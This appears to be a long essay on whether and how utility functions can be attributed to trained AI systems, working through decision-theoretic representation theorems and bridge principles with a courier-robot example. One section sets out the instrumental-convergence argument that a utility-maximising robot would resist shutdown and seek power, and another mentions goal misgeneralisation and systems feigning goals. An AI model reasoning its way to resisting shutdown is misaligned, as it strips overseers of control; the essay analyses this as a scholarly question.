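# Attributing utility functions to trained AI systems: bridge principles and the scope of coherence theorems

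## What it means to say a trained system has a utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the option a chooser prefers always has the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe shoppers, voters and insurance buyers, and philosophers use them to explain what makes a person's preferences coherent. AI safety researchers also apply the idea to machines, many of which are learned agents, meaning that their behavior was produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Nobody wrote down what such a system prefers, so the claim that it has a utility function needs evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on what the claim means.

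### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Decision theory starts from a preference relation, which compares options in pairs by whether one is "at least as preferred as" the other. Suppose a courier dispatcher prefers parcels to arrive early (E) rather than on time (T), and on time rather than late (L). Any three descending numbers represent this ranking, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1, so the ranking alone does not determine how much better E is than T.

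Finding that out requires lotteries, which are options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed offering the chooser a gamble between the best and worst outcomes and finding the odds at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holiday destinations, and it also works for parcels. We can set the utility of L at 0 and that of E at 1. Suppose the dispatcher is indifferent between T for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of E and a 1/4 chance of L. T then has the same utility as the lottery. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, so the utility of T is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

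We can now use the numbers to rank options that she has not yet compared. Suppose the ring road always gets a parcel there on time (T), for an expected utility of 0.75. On a weekday, the road through the town centre gives a 0.6 chance of E and a 0.4 chance of L, for an expected utility of 0.6, so the ring road ranks higher. On a Sunday, the chance of E rises to 0.9 and the centre ranks higher. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, T gets 4, the weekday centre 3.4 and the Sunday centre 4.6, and the order is the same. The zero and the unit are conventions, and changing them does not alter the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

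The dispatcher never has to do this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that someone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms "can be represented as maximising expected utility". This representation describes the pattern of her preferences but not how she arrives at them.

### A robot trained by reward

Suppose the firm now replaces its drivers with a robot. The robot has cameras, motors and a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) determine how it turns images into steering. The robot's policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines a policy as a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing the next action from the history so far. The rule can exist even if no one has written it out.

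Engineers set the parameters by training. The robot drives, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to high scores more likely. This cycle repeats many times. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a form of search through possible policies for one that maximises expected future reward. Designers write some reward functions by hand and obtain others by training a second network to predict how a person would rate the robot's behaviour.

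Suppose the firm's engineers copy the dispatcher's numbers into the reward function: 1 point for an early parcel, 0.75 for one on time, and 0 for a late one. The engineers use this function to train the robot, which will drive the same way if they switch the scoring off when training ends. If the function expresses anyone's preferences, they are the dispatcher's. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), for instance, uses a reward function to represent a human's preferences over policies: the human prefers one policy to another if it earns the higher average reward. The trained robot may not rank anything the same way, so copying the dispatcher's numbers into the reward function doesn't show that the robot has her utility function.

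There is also reason to expect a trained system's utility function to differ from its reward function. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, a process that favours reaching the goal favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Turner also describes a choice between the task and the score. The courier robot would face such a choice if it could either deliver a parcel for no points or get points without delivering one. Every delivery in training earned points, so we cannot tell from the training record which the robot would choose. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, one family of training methods, and grants that a system could come to pursue reward for its own sake. Levine likewise holds that a trained system often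 does not adopt the reward function as its effective utility function, especially where the conditions of use differ from those of training. The two functions may coincide in a given system, but we would have to discover this by studying the system, because it is not true by definition.

### Three claims

"The robot has a utility function" can mean that its past choices fit one, that a utility function predicts its future choices, or that something inside it works as one. The literature uses the phrase "expected utility maximiser" for all three. The encyclopedia's "can be represented as" requires only that a utility function fit the given preferences. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, stipulates a function whose expectation the agent maximises in any decision tree, so it also covers choices that nobody has observed. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which attributes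 utilities to language models, applies the term to agents that "attempt to maximize their expected utility", which seems to describe an internal process.

The evidence for the claim about past choices is a log. Suppose the robot took the ring road every weekday for a year and the centre every Sunday. With E at 1, T at 0.75 and L at 0, each of those choices had the higher expected utility, so the function fits. So does every other function with E at 1, L at 0 and T anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, since the log contains no choice that would narrow the range. A log can also rule functions out. If the robot had taken the centre on weekdays and the ring road on Sundays, no function that ranks early parcels above late ones would fit. But a log supports a utility function only if the choices in it affected the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*,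 imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No path is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing cheese. Similarly, if both roads always brought the parcel on time, the robot's log would not support any utility function over arrival times, because it would fit all of them.

A utility function that fits the log may still predict later choices wrongly. Suppose that in the town where the robot trained, the pavements in the centre are empty exactly when the traffic is light. One function ranks arrival times. Another assigns a high number to driving past empty pavements, a low number to driving past crowded ones and a middling number to taking the ring road. Both fit the year's log perfectly. But in a town where rain clears the pavements and jams the streets, the first function predicts that the robot will take the ring road on a wet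 weekday, while the second predicts that it will drive through the centre. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals may be impossible to tell apart by behaviour during training and yet lead to different behaviour outside it. Supporting a claim about future choices therefore requires evidence from choices that were not used to fit the function, preferably made in conditions unlike those of the log.

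Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a set colour and shape, most of them on one object first and then on a second. The reward function gave +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects a hundred times. They fitted one score per object to three quarters of the data and used the scores to predict which object in each remaining pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

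That is good evidence for a predictive ranking that the reward function did not contain, since training never rewarded a choice between two goals. It falls well short of showing expected utility, because the agents chose between objects, not lotteries. Brown and Young also took the held-out pairs from the same kind of maze and the same 24 objects as the fitted pairs.

Prediction also depends on what the robot takes to be true. If it drives into the jammed centre on a wet weekday, it may rank pavements, or rank arrival times but have a bad estimate of wet-weather traffic. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both a goal and a model of the world from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two are consistent with the same behaviour. Correcting the traffic estimate should change the robot's route if a bad estimate was the cause, but not if the robot ranks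 pavements.

The claim about the inside of the robot has to be investigated differently. Suppose two robots drive identically. One looks up each turn in a table indexed by day and street corner. The other estimates the chances of E, T and L for each road, weights them by stored values and takes the road with the highest total. Their logs are the same, and so are the best predictions about them as long as conditions don't change. Only the second robot has a part that functions as a utility function. To show this, an engineer would have to find the stored value for E, lower it, and see the robot give up the Sunday drive through the centre. The claim about the inside can also be true when the claim about past choices is false. A robot could weigh arrival times in this way but steer so badly that it takes the wrong road half the time, leaving a log that fits no sensible utility function.

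Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons for examining a system's internals. A system that fails at a task may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with one goal may act as though it had another when that serves its purposes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal square one step at a time. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the model places some value on keys or mistakes them for part of the task.

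The researchers also trained probes, which are small models that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered plans several steps long and a rough map of the grid, including the locations of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with what the probes found. These results are evidence of something like beliefs and plans, but they don't show that the network stores a value for each outcome, which the inner claim about a utility function requires. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measurement could be objective, because the investigator must first decide which goal to look for and how finely to specify it (this piece of cheese, any cheese, or the end of hunger). In their view, a successful attribution only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

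### Why the attribution matters

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what a system would do in situations it has not yet faced, and people often predict this by assuming that the system has a utility function. Tarsney sets out the reasoning. Staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, acquiring resources and, more generally, having power are useful for a very wide range of final goals. A system that chooses well by its own utility function therefore has some reason to pursue them, nearly whatever that function ranks highest. If the courier robot maximises the expected number of early parcels, it delivers none after someone shuts it down, so resisting shutdown has the higher expected utility unless something else in the function outweighs the loss. Fears about misaligned values, meaning values other than those the designers intended, often rest on the same assumption, with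 the added concern that the function may rank highly some outcome that people would reject.

Tarsney's formal results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". In a footnote, he says he is sceptical of one defence of this assumption, that optimisation will weed out systems open to sure losses.

It matters which of the three claims that assumption involves. The robot's log contains only choices between two roads, never a choice between a delivery and the robot's own off switch. A function that fits the log therefore can't predict what the robot would do about the switch until someone assigns a value to being switched off. That prediction requires a function that holds far outside the conditions of the log. Evidence about the robot's internal workings could support extending the function that far, if it showed that the part that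 weighs early parcels against late ones would also operate when the switch was at stake.

All three claims face the difficulty of applying decision theory to a machine. The theorems take preferences over options as given, but the robot has parameters, camera images and motor commands, none of which is labelled "preference", "option" or "outcome". Someone has to state that a left turn at the lights counts as choosing a lottery over E and L, and explain why. A bridge principle is a statement of this kind: it specifies which features of a real system the terms of a formal theory stand for, and under what conditions. The questions are whether attributing a utility function to a learned agent requires a bridge principle, what the principle would have to contain for each of the three claims, and whether it can be derived from the pressure on capable systems to avoid losses, the training process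 or the recorded choices of language models.

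## What representation theorems prove

A representation theorem links axioms, which are conditions on how a chooser compares options, to an assignment of numbers that reproduces those comparisons. In the simplest case, there are finitely many options and none involves risk. Some assignment of numbers then matches the chooser's ranking if and only if she can compare every pair of options and her comparisons are transitive, meaning that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C.

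Numbers of this kind don't determine which gambles an agent prefers. If the courier robot ranks early (E), on-time (T) and late (L) parcels as the dispatcher did, both 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 match its ranking. A lottery with a 40% chance of E and a 60% chance of L has an expected value of 1.8 on the first set of numbers, which is below the 2 for T, and 40.6 on the second, which is above it. We need the robot's preferences over gambles to settle whether it prefers the lottery to T, so von Neumann and Morgenstern started their 1944 theorem from such preferences.

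### The four axioms

The theorem covers every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. For any two lotteries X and Y and any probability p, these lotteries include the mixture pX + (1−p)Y, which yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. A lottery with other lotteries as prizes counts as the simple lottery that gives each outcome the same overall probability.

We can write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Indifference, X ~ Y, means that both hold. The axioms, as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on arguments in AI safety, gives them, apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

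- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The chooser can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Comparisons carry over along a chain.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of a third lottery to both sides leaves the order unchanged.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A gamble between the best and the worst beats the middle option if the chance of the best is high enough, and loses to it if that chance is low enough.

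The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that X ≽ Y holds exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y. A single violation anywhere in the set of lotteries therefore rules out every such function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Completeness is automatic for economists who equate preference with choice. On that view, a robot at a junction satisfies Completeness because it always takes some route. But if preference is something that explains choice, an agent can lack a strict preference between two options either because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, which Completeness forbids. EJT's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent between them will prefer the egg once we add a dollar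 to it, while someone with a preferential gap may still have no preference. A robot that splits its trips evenly between two routes could be indifferent or have a preferential gap, and we would have to improve one route slightly to find out which.

Preferences that each look reasonable can together violate Transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that delivers electric shocks at settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, and each step up pays $10,000, so he prefers every setting to the one below it. Yet he prefers setting 0 to the agony of setting 1,000. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign each setting a higher number than the one below it, but assign setting 1,000 a lower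 number than setting 0.

Many people violate Independence in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. That leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people take the chance of $2,500. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, preferring the sure $2,400 in the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring the chance of $2,500 in the second requires it to be smaller. So no utility function over these amounts of money fits both preferences.

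Continuity excludes outcomes that are infinitely bad. Suppose a designer wants the robot to prefer an on-time delivery to any gamble between an early delivery and hitting a pedestrian, however small the chance of a collision. No real number is low enough to serve as the collision's utility and represent that preference. Such a preference is also hard to follow in practice. The encyclopedia notes that people who say they would never risk death for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Similarly, if a robot accepted no risk of collision for a better delivery, many of its trips would be hard to justify.

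The theorem gives no reason to expect that any person or machine satisfies the axioms. Some philosophers argue that agents that violate them can be led into trades that leave them worse off. That argument needs premises of its own because, as EJT observes, the theorem does not mention losses or exploitation.

### Building the utility function

The proof shows how to calculate the utilities. It sets u(E) = 1 and u(L) = 0, then compares getting T for certain with gambles between E and L. Independence implies that raising the chance of E always improves the gamble, so the agent prefers T when that chance is below a single threshold and the gamble when it is above. If the threshold is 70%, then u(T) = 0.7.

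Continuity then rules out a strict preference at the border. If the robot preferred T at exactly 70%, it would also prefer T at some slightly higher chance, and the border would not be at 70%. The same reasoning rules out a strict preference for the gamble. By Completeness, the robot must therefore be indifferent between T and a 70% chance of E with a 30% chance of L. So u(T) is 0.7, which is within the range consistent with the robot's log but below the 0.75 in its reward function.

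Now consider a lottery over all three outcomes, with a 50% chance of E, a 40% chance of T and a 10% chance of L. Independence lets us replace T with the gamble that the robot regards as equally good, which gives a 70% chance of E and a 30% chance of L. T's 40% then splits into 28% for E and 12% for L, so the lottery is exactly as good as a 78% chance of E and a 22% chance of L. The proof in *Measure of Morality* (2025), a work on the mathematics of egalitarian ethics, repeats this substitution for each outcome, which reduces a lottery of any length to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The better of two lotteries is the one that reduces to the higher chance of the best outcome. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility (here 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78), so the rule of maximising expected utility follows from the axioms.

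### What the numbers leave undetermined

The zero and the unit are conventions, as they were for the dispatcher, and they are the only arbitrary choices in the construction. If another function v represents the same preferences, it must also make T equal in value to the 70% gamble, so v(T) = 0.7 × v(E) + 0.3 × v(L). Choosing v(E) and v(L) therefore fixes v(T). If v(E) = 5 and v(L) = 1, for example, then v(T) = 3.8. In general, the functions that represent the same preferences as u are exactly those of the form v = au + b, where a is positive.

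Only statements that hold on all of these scales describe the robot's preferences. The relative sizes of the gaps qualify, because the ratio of the gap between L and T to the gap between T and E is 7 to 3 on every scale. The statement "An on-time parcel is worth 70% as much as an early one" doesn't, because the figure is 76% when E is 5 and L is 1. Similarly, u(L) = 0 doesn't mean that a late parcel is worth nothing to the robot, or that the robot would be just as content with no delivery at all, an outcome we haven't placed on the scale.

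Comparisons between choosers fail for the same reason. In the encyclopedia's example, two people have identical preferences over three holidays and over every lottery between them, but one would be thrilled with the best holiday, while the other considers all three bad and that one the least bad. Similarly, two robots that both assign 0.7 to T need not care equally about punctuality, and a robot whose function assigns a million to E need not pursue early delivery any harder than one whose function assigns it 1.

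### When nobody supplies the probabilities

The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are given, but on a real road nobody tells the robot that it has a 60% chance of being early. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. He started with outcomes and states of the world, such as rain or no rain. He defined an act as any assignment of an outcome to every state.

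Suppose the robot prefers E to L and must choose between two acts. The first yields E if it rains and L otherwise. The second yields E if there is a football match and L otherwise. If the robot prefers the first act, Savage counts it as treating rain as likelier than a match. This inference requires that the robot still favor the same event when we change the prizes, and that an outcome be equally good in every state. Both requirements are among Savage's six axioms. Three of the others are that preferences over acts are complete and transitive, that states in which two acts have the same outcome don't affect the choice between them (his counterpart of Independence), and that the chooser is not indifferent between everything. The last is that the chooser can divide the possibilities into events so unlikely that changing the outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.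 From these axioms Savage derived exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit.

EJT describes Savage's theorem as an "if and only if", like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The encyclopedia correctly states only the "if". A robot that distinguishes only between rain and no rain could maximise expected utility and still violate the last axiom, because that axiom requires very unlikely events and the robot has none.

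Savage's result requires preferences over a vast range of acts, many of which make no sense. An outcome must include everything that affects its value, so if the robot cares about wet parcels, "early and dry after an open-air trip through dry weather" is one outcome and its rainy counterpart is another. But the theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including the act that yields the dry-weather trip when it rains. The states must also be independent of what the chooser does. If the robot thinks its route affects the traffic, "the centre is jammed" is not a suitable state, and someone must find a description of the world that the robot regards as unaffected by its choice. As the encyclopedia points out, this requires already knowing something about the beliefs that the theorem was meant to reveal.

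Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that avoids these demands, and Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) sets out the theorems behind it. In Jeffrey's theory the options are propositions, such as "the parcel arrives late", and each has a probability and a utility. Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) gives the example "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The swim may or may not bring on cramp, and its utility is the average of the utilities of those two cases, weighted by how likely each is given the swim. The case with cramp divides again, according to whether the swimmer drowns. Bolker assumed that every proposition divides further in this way, so the theory has no final outcomes whose value is independent of belief.

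Jeffrey's theory also never requires the chooser to imagine impossible gambles, such as Broome's example of a bet in which tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss. Each proposition keeps the probability that the chooser actually gives it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends this approach for agents that are part of the world they reason about, because it can include propositions about the agent's own actions and leave out whatever the agent considers impossible.

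Bolker's axioms require preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to meet two further conditions, averaging and impartiality. Averaging places "A or B" between A and B in the ranking when the two can't both be true. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally likely. The test joins each of them, with "or", to a third proposition that is better or worse, and checks whether the results are equally good. The axiom requires the answer to be the same whichever third proposition we use. Jeffrey defended it by saying that "the axiom is there because we need it".

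Under these weaker demands, preferences fix probability and utility only jointly, so we can change both at once without altering any preference. If V is the utility function, with the value of a certainty set at 0, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rational choice gives the permitted changes as P′ = P(1 + λV) and V′ = V(1 + λ)/(1 + λV), for any λ within bounds set by the highest and lowest values of V. The table applies this to the robot with λ = 0.5.

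| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Early or on time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| On time | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Early or late | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| On time or late | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Late | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −2 |

V and V′ rank the six propositions identically, including the tie in the middle. Yet a late parcel is likelier than an early one under P and half as likely under P′. The utility gap between on time and late is smaller than the gap between early and on time under V, but twice as large under V′. A robot's preferences could therefore satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and we still could not tell from them whether it expects to be late. The philosopher James Joyce showed that if we add the chooser's judgements of which propositions are likelier, and these judgements satisfy suitable axioms of their own, the probability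 function is again unique and the utility function is fixed except for its zero and unit. Applying his result to the robot requires evidence about its beliefs as well as its preferences.

### Utility from a finite record

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker concern preferences over infinitely many options, but a log of a system's choices can cover only finitely many. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, a proposal for testing AI systems, that some of the classical axioms, such as continuity, have no content for a finite collection of options. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem instead starts from a finite list of purchases.

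Each entry in the list records some prices and the bundle of goods that the chooser bought with her whole budget. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if she bought it when she could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such purchases connects them. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, A did not cost less than B when she bought B. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if some utility function explains all of them, meaning that each bundle she bought had the highest utility of any she could afford at the time. The function can always be continuous, increasing in the goods and concave, which means roughly that further units never add more utility than earlier ones did.

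Suppose the robot has 10 units of battery charge a day and decides how many parcels and letters to deliver. On Monday a parcel takes 1 unit and a letter takes 2. On Tuesday a parcel takes 2 units and a letter takes 1. The robot delivers 8 parcels and 1 letter on Monday, and 4 parcels and 2 letters on Tuesday, using 10 units each day. Tuesday's bundle would have taken only 8 units on Monday, so Monday's bundle is revealed preferred to it. Monday's bundle would have taken 17 units on Tuesday, so the robot could not have chosen it then, and its choices pass the test.

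If only Monday's deliveries change, to 2 parcels and 4 letters, they again take 10 units, and Tuesday's bundle would still have taken 8 on Monday. But Monday's new bundle would also have taken only 8 units on Tuesday. On each day, the robot could have delivered the other day's bundle and had enough charge left to deliver more. A utility function that increases with deliveries would have to rank each bundle above the other, so no such function exists, and the choices fail. The condition that more is better is needed because a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any choices.

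Afriat's theorem also gives a way to calculate a utility function. For each purchase t, with bundle x(t) and prices p(t), we look for a utility level u(t) and a positive weight λ(t) such that u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × p(t) · (x(s) − x(t)) for every pair of purchases s and t. The term p(t) · (x(s) − x(t)) is how much more bundle s costs than bundle t at the prices of purchase t. In the example that passes, if both weights are 1, Monday's bundle must have a utility between 2 and 7 units higher than Tuesday's.

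Any gap in that range will do. For m parcels and n letters, a gap of 2 yields a function equal to the smaller of m + 2n − 8 and 2m + n − 10. A gap of 5 yields the smaller of m + 2n − 5 and 2m + n − 10. Under both functions, the robot's actual delivery on each day is the best available. But the functions give opposite rankings in a new choice between 8 parcels with 1 letter and 5 parcels with 3 letters. The function with the smaller gap assigns these bundles values of 2 and 3, and the other assigns them 5 and 3.

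More data of the same kind would narrow the range without reducing it to a single function, and the same is true in the lottery case. If we know that u(T) lies between 0.6 and 0.9, offering the robot a choice between T and a 75% chance of E will halve the interval, unless the robot is indifferent. Ten well-chosen offers will shrink its width to about 0.0003. But no finite number of strict preferences fixes u(T) exactly, and none of these offers involves an outcome outside the three we started with. Andrews stresses that a system that passes a complete test of this type can't fail any further test of its rationality on the same data. To decide between the remaining functions, we need new choices or another kind of evidence.

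Afriat's functions rank bundles and involve no probabilities. Andrews also presents a finite test for expected utility, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The chooser buys claims that pay out in particular states, and the purchases pass if and only if one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money explain them all. For example, suppose that on Monday someone buys more of a claim that pays if it rains than of a claim that pays if it stays dry, and on Tuesday she does the reverse. With the same beliefs and utility function on both days, only a change in prices can explain the switch. Her purchases therefore fail the test if the price of the rain claim, relative to that of the dry-weather claim, was higher on Monday than on Tuesday.

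### What the theorems start from

All of these results are conditional. If a relation ≽ over lotteries, acts or propositions, or a list of bundles chosen at known prices, satisfies the axioms, then suitable numbers exist. The proofs derive the numbers from the preferences, but this doesn't show which is more basic in the chooser. The encyclopedia's entry on rational choice notes that one can often go in a circle, from preferences to probabilities and utilities and back to preferences, and that representation is therefore not the same as grounding.

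The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts from a preference relation, which we have to derive from facts about the robot. Suppose the robot's policy is partly random, and on weekdays it takes the ring road on 80% of trips and the centre on 20%. The ring road yields T, and the centre yields a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of L. If we count the more frequent choice as the preferred one, the robot prefers T to the gamble, and u(T) is above 0.6. If we count the robot as indifferent because it sometimes takes each road, u(T) is exactly 0.6. If the 20% is noise that engineers added to make the robot explore, we might ignore the trips and infer the preference from the network's scores for the two roads before the noise is added. The theorem is true on all three readings, and its axioms give no reason to choose one over another.

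## Bridge principles, and whether utility needs them

Deciding what to count as the courier robot's preference is like the choice physicists once faced about what to count as a temperature. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over how a term in a formal theory comes to stand for something in the world, and much of what they found applies to the robot.

### How theories reach the world

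Carl Hempel, in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), divided a theory into internal principles and bridge principles. The internal principles of the kinetic theory of gases describe molecules that move at random, collide and obey the laws of mechanics. A bridge principle connects these molecules to something a thermometer can measure: the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. With this principle, the theory implies that heating a gas in a sealed container will raise its pressure. Hempel held that without bridge principles a theory would explain nothing and nobody could test it.

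Ernest Nagel had used similar links in *The Structure of Science* (1961) to explain how one theory can absorb another. The laws of thermodynamics use the word "temperature" and mechanics does not, so deriving those laws from mechanics requires a premise that connects the two vocabularies. Nagel allowed that such a premise might be a consequence of what the words mean, a convention that scientists adopt, or a factual hypothesis that needs evidence. "The robot prefers the road it takes more often" could be any of these, but it could turn out to be false only if it is a factual hypothesis.

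Evidence for such a hypothesis can be hard to get, even in physics. We measure length with a rod, but we need another rod to check that the first keeps its length when we move it, and the same doubt applies to the second. Hans Reichenbach concluded in *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928) that we have to stipulate which objects count as keeping their length, and he called this a coordinative definition. In *Scientific Representation: Paradoxes of Perspective* (2008), Bas van Fraassen describes the difficulty as circular, because saying what a quantity is and saying what counts as measuring it each require the other.

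To read a temperature from the height of a mercury column, we must know how height depends on temperature, but to discover that we already need to measure temperature. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) recounts how scientists made progress despite this circularity. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. We could check a trained system similarly, by comparing how often it picks an option, what it gives up to get it and how its internal scores rank it. Disagreement would show that at least one of these doesn't measure preference, though agreement wouldn't prove that any of them does.

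Ronald Giere moved the discussion from laws to models. In his *Explaining Science* (1988), a theory supplies idealised models, such as a pendulum without friction, and a scientist hypothesises that a real system is similar to one of them. But even very different things are similar in some respect. A mug and a dog, to use an example from Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation* (2022), can both be in East London. Giere therefore held that a claim of similarity is empty until someone specifies in what respects and to what degree the things are similar.

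Nguyen and Frigg's own account starts with a shipbuilder who tows a scale model through a tank to find out how powerful an engine the real ship needs. Suppose the model is a hundredth of the ship's length. Towing it at the ship's speed produces the wrong wave pattern. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude found that the patterns match when the speeds are in the ratio of the square roots of the lengths, so the model of a ship meant to sail at 20 knots should be towed at 2 knots. He also found that, at those speeds, the resistance from making waves is proportional to the amount of water each hull displaces. The ship displaces a million times as much water as the model, so the shipbuilder must multiply the model's wave resistance by a million.

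Nguyen and Frigg call such a rule a key. In their account, a model represents a target if the model denotes it, scientists use the model to display some of its features, a key converts those features into others, and the user ascribes at least one of the converted features to the target. The ascription may be false, because a model can represent its target inaccurately. Keys depend on the field and the purpose, so philosophers can't supply them. Some rest on theory and measurement, as Froude's did, and others on convention, as when a colour on litmus paper stands for a level of acidity. Sartori's *Smugglers of reference* examines a rival account meant to work without denotation, but the shipbuilder would still need the factor of a million.

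### Bridges from logic to belief

Philosophers of logic use "bridge principle" for a different kind of link. "It is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" imply that the match is off. This is a fact about sentences, and it doesn't by itself settle what anyone should believe. John MacFarlane therefore looked for principles that connect logical implication to norms of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives their general form: if some premises imply a conclusion, a norm governs a person's attitudes to them. The norm may be an obligation, a permission or just a reason. It may favour believing the conclusion or only not disbelieving it. It may apply only to the attitude to the conclusion, to the attitudes to premises and conclusion separately, or to the combination of these attitudes. These options give 18 possible principles.

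The most natural bridge principle is that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply. The objections to it come largely from Gilbert Harman. Someone who discovers that her beliefs imply an absurdity should usually give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting the absurdity. And if she believes she is wearing blue socks, she has no reason to add the belief that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly.

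MacFarlane's bridge principles end in a norm, whereas a bridge principle for utility ends in a description of a system. In both cases, though, many bridges are compatible with the same theorem, and the most obvious one may be wrong. The two kinds are also easy to confuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a common way to connect ideal standards of rationality to real people is to say that people ought to approximate them. Even if robots ought to do so too, that gives us no reason to expect that a particular robot does.

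### What a bridge for utility has to fix

A bridge principle that applies decision theory to a learned agent must specify the system's boundary, its options, its outcomes, which fact counts as preferring, the range of conditions it covers and how much error it allows.

The boundary matters because a machine as a whole can make different trade-offs from one of its parts. Suppose the robot has an emergency brake, wired separately from its neural network, that stops it whenever a pedestrian is within two metres. The robot as a whole gives up early deliveries to avoid collisions. If the brake always acted first during training, the network might not give up anything to avoid them. With a language model, we have to decide whether the system is only the trained parameters or also includes the company's standing instructions, the rule that turns scores into words and any software that lets the model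 act.

An analyst also has to define the robot's options. Its network issues a steering angle twenty times a second, and she must group thousands of these angles into "taking the ring road". She must also decide which roads the robot could have taken. If its map omits a road through the park, the robot hasn't rejected that road by never using it. Expected utility also requires probabilities, and the robot's estimates may differ from traffic statistics. Suppose the statistics give the centre a 60% chance of an early arrival, the robot estimates 40%, and its utility for an on-time parcel is 0.5. The ring road then has the higher expected utility only if the analyst uses the robot's estimate.

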